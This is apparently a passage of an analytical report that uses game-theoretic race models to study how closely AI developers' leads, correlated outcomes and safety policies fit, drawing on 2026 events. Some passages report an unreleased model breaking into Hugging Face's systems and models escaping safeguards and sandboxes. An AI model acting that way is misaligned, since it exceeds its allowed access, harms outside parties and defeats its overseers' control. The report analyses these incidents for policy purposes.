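| Study | Lead | Outcome correlation | Number of rivals |
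|---|---|---|---|
| Nieken and Sliwka | Part of the model tested | Part of the model tested | One |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | Comes from players' earlier choices | Not varied, because progress is certain | One |
| Pham and colleagues | Comes from players' earlier choices | Not varied, because progress is certain | One to four, but payoffs change too |
| Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach | Partly random, through the order of home games | Not varied | One |
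| *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* | Comes from earlier returns | Depends on what the funds buy | Many |

One experiment could separate all three. The organizers would give a randomly chosen player a head start of half a standard deviation, equivalent to Alder's three weeks. A safe move would produce a fixed result, and a shortcut would produce one drawn from a bell curve with the same average. Any penalty would apply to both winners and losers and be too small to change the predictions.

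The model predicts that a leader with one rival always plays safe if each player's shortcut has a separate draw, but takes the shortcut half the time if a single draw decides both (ρ = 1). With three rivals and separate draws, it predicts that the leader always takes the shortcut. People who merely protect a lead would play safe in all three cases.

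## How closely AI developers fit the models

Researchers can't randomly assign a head start to an AI company, as they can to a player in an experiment, so evidence about real developers has to come from test scores, published safety rules and what the companies did in 2026. Worked figures without a named source are again this report's own calculations.

### How long anyone stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

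The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counts models, not companies, and one OpenAI model often overtook another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until the company released o1, which led for another 98, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. By Epoch's scores, a succession of OpenAI models also led for almost all of the time from December 2025 to June 2026.

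At the end of that period, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a gap much smaller than either score's confidence interval, which is about 11 points wide or more. Epoch counts any increase as a change at the top, and notes that several stays at the top would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Other gaps are wider. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best models anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

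### Why seven weeks is not yet a lead

Turning these gaps into a lead (d) requires knowing the standard deviation of a shortcut's result, which could be days or months. The table shows what a seven-week head start would mean in a two-developer race with unrelated results.

| Standard deviation of a shortcut | Lead (d) | Chance that a gambling laggard beats a safe leader (m = 0) | Leader's choice if m = 0.1 |
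|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 3.5 | 0.02% | Safe |
| 6 weeks | 1.17 | 12% | Safe |
| 26 weeks | 0.27 | 39% | Shortcut |

Seven weeks is how long a typical model stayed at the top, which nobody knew until another model replaced it, so it doesn't measure a head start either. A company that is one day ahead can stay in front for two months if its rivals have nothing ready to release. Release dates can also hide a lead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back for safety reasons, and a model that nobody outside can use does not appear in a public ranking.

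Even converting points into months is uncertain. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8-point lag of downloadable models with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to cross. The same distance on the index corresponds to four months in one comparison and more than eight in the other.

Without the standard deviation, it is also hard to count the leader's rivals. In June 2026, at least nine developers had a model within 13 points of the top of Epoch's index, but only Anthropic was within one point of OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark were six to seven points behind. OpenAI had one serious rival if shortcuts typically shift a result by one point, but at least eight if they shift it by ten. A leader might take shortcuts against that many rivals even if it would avoid them against one.

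It is also unclear whether AI companies are competing for a single prize. OpenAI wrote in November 2026, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that it believes in competition among several successful companies, not in a race with a "sole winner". This describes what the company wants. If the market also worked this way, a developer would lose less by falling behind, and a modest penalty would deter more laggards from taking shortcuts.

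### What developers have in common

Developers often adopt the same methods. By June 2025, Epoch's list included reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. If this approach had stopped producing gains, all four would have slowed together, which is what a high outcome correlation (ρ) means. Their results could still differ because each company applies the approach in its own way.

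A laggard can also learn from a rival's finished model. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI reports more attempts to misuse AI, including by groups that want to distill its models (train another model on their answers). A distilled model may acquire some of the original's abilities and some of its flaws, so distillation could raise both ρ and the failure correlation (φ).

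Shared evaluators mainly affect φ. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organizations that will assess its models and safeguards from within the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. If a rival used the same assessors and they all missed the same dangerous behavior, it could go undetected at both companies. This is less likely with four assessors than with one.

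Test incidents at Meta and Google in 2026 involved the same outside contractor, Irregular. Sharing a contractor could plausibly make failures coincide, but two incidents are not enough to calculate φ. We would also need to know how many tests with Irregular went well, and how often similar incidents happened without it.

Safeguards may also become more alike. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safety measure if it can do so at a similar or lower cost. Such matching should make failures rarer but more likely to coincide. The net effect can still be good. If two unrelated safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one fails. With a common safeguard that fails 5 percent of the time, that chance is 5 percent.

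### Why nobody has measured the correlations

To measure ρ, researchers would have to know how far each developer expected to get, how far it got, and which safety work it skipped. Developers rarely publish any of this. Scores alone are misleading because most developers improve every year, so two developers' scores can rise together even if their unexpected gains and setbacks are unrelated.

There are also too few cases to estimate the correlation precisely. Seventeen models have led Epoch's index since GPT-4. If researchers had that many pairs of shortcuts and found a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.79. In the basic model, a leader with no mean advantage plays safe at the lower end of that range and often copies the laggard at the upper end.

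Measuring φ is harder still because serious failures are rare. If one shortcut in a hundred fails and φ is 0.5, researchers who examined 50 pairs of shortcuts would find no double failures 78 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent if failures were independent. Finding none would therefore be very weak evidence that failures are independent.

Public reports of incidents can also make it hard to tell whether failures at different developers coincided. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other leading developers came under more scrutiny after their models escaped safeguards and *sandboxes*, the isolated computer systems where companies test them. Once one company discloses an escape, others have a reason to check their own records, so several disclosures in one summer could mean that the failures happened around the same time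 or only that the companies found them then.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Two companies have written down how a rival's position or behavior may affect their own safety work. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The version that took effect in February 2026 promises to delay a model in two situations.

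In the first situation, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a similar argument. It will then delay its models until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

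The policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, or if the company cannot tell how good they are. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This resembles the case in which a developer that avoids a shortcut gives up ground without removing the danger from a reckless rival. Anthropic adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, a loss that the contest between Alder and Birch leaves out. It also writes that this situation had not yet arisen.

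OpenAI's rule depends on the rival's safeguards rather than the size of the lead. Under the April 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

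| Situation | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Far ahead with a very capable model | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead is gone | No separate rule |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Delays until its own are as good | No separate rule |
| A rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay | May lower its own safeguards, on three conditions |

Anthropic's first promise closely matches the behavior of the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up. The promise may not constrain the company much, because a developer that cares only about winning would also play safe if it had a long lead and the developers' outcomes were unrelated. The promise matters more if outcomes are closely correlated, because a leader that cares only about winning would then sometimes copy the laggard's shortcut.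 OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level on Epoch's index in June 2026, so neither could easily have shown that it was far ahead.

The second promise is like the strategy of matching an equally advanced rival when a disaster would harm both developers and their failures are likely to coincide. Both can then settle on working safely, but only if each can verify what the other is doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

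OpenAI's first condition depends on φ, because joining a reckless rival adds much less danger when the two developers' failures tend to coincide. OpenAI would have to estimate φ, which nobody has measured. The third condition offers firmer protection. Two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other, because only one of them can be the more protective.

Companies also decide for themselves when their rules apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports Anthropic's view that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered costly measures or even a pause. A rule about a "significant lead" could create a similar incentive, since Anthropic could avoid a delay by judging that its lead was too small.

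Neither rule is permanent. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who took significant responsibility for Anthropic's rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy, including when rivals did not make similar commitments. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in any circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios, so its clause may change.

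### Whether the 2026 pauses were a leader playing safe

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, by the end of November Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

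These seemingly cautious decisions fit the basic contest poorly. When the developers' results are unrelated and the shortcut carries no penalty, only the leader should play safe, and the laggard should gamble. But the top two companies on Epoch's June index both slowed down. Anthropic's delay was also almost as long as a typical model's stay at the top, which is a large sacrifice in a close race.

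OpenAI describes the September pause as having a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In the basic model, a leader plays safe because doing so improves its chance of winning, so caution does not put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company has reasons to emphasize what it gave up by being cautious, but if that description is accurate, OpenAI was weighing something besides winning.

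A contest with shared disasters fits AI developers better, because two developers who are level may then both work safely. A developer only a few days behind may still take the shortcut, however, and Epoch's scores are too imprecise to distinguish a lead of a few days from a tie.

The September pause may have been a response to a setback rather than a choice of the safe strategy. A developer that has to stop and repair the damage from a shortcut looks much like a cautious one from outside. OpenAI writes that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and that it significantly restructured its research systems afterwards. This suggests that at least part of the slowdown resulted from a setback, although it does not show that the company had knowingly skipped any safety work.

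Several explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The leader is protecting its lead | Only the developer in front slows down, and doing so helps it win | OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, and OpenAI reported a competitive cost |
| Incidents forced repairs | Slowdowns follow failures, whoever is ahead | OpenAI restructured its systems after the July breach |
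| Company rules required more work | Slowdowns follow new levels of capability | OpenAI required stronger safeguards once it rated Astra "Critical" |
| Companies want to protect their reputation or influence regulation | They publicize their restraint and ask for rules | Both companies called for rules or common standards |

The evidence for incidents is the most direct, because OpenAI itself links its new safeguards to the breach. OpenAI's own rules probably mattered too. *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, gives Astra OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, which no earlier model had received. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The evidence for reputation and regulation is weaker, since a company sincerely worried about a disaster would also ask for rules.

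OpenAI held back one model but released another under restrictions. On November 5, it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which is built to find and exploit security flaws and also has the "Critical" rating. These decisions are closer to choosing how much safety work to do than to choosing between all of it and none.

A change in the lead would better test whether the race or incidents explain a company's pauses. Slowing down only while in front and speeding up after a rival passes would point to the race, while slowing down after incidents regardless of rank would point to the incidents. There have been few pauses, all within a few months, so there has been little chance to distinguish the two explanations.

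### Proposals to slow down together

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down because advances could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". On November 30, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold. The same day, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments and independent tests.

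As with Alder and Birch, such an agreement can benefit both sides only if shortcuts are costly or a disaster would harm both. OpenAI makes a similar argument for common standards, saying they would protect cautious developers from a competitive disadvantage. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it also presents international standards as a way to solve collective action problems, in which all parties end up worse off because each pursues its own interest.

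An equal slowdown would also suit the leader, because a lucky result would be less likely to change the order. The chief executives who backed the idea led the two companies at the top of Epoch's index in June. Business Today links to a report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have been accused of slowing AI progress, under a headline that gives safety and market control as possible motives. Support from a developer that is clearly behind would be stronger evidence of concern about shared disasters, because that developer would be giving up some of its chance to catch up.

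Any agreement would require companies to know more about one another. OpenAI writes that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, much as Alder and Birch choose without seeing each other's choice. This lack of information also makes it hard for OpenAI to use its clause on rivals, which requires rigorous confirmation that another developer's safeguards are weaker.

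OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and suggests using it with other tests to set capability thresholds. If rivals did the same, researchers could track the gaps between companies more closely and might eventually estimate how often the companies' progress speeds up or stalls together. But the rivals would also learn the gaps, which is dangerous in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues when developers are nearly level and a small advantage decides the race. Publishing safeguards along with capabilities would therefore be safer.
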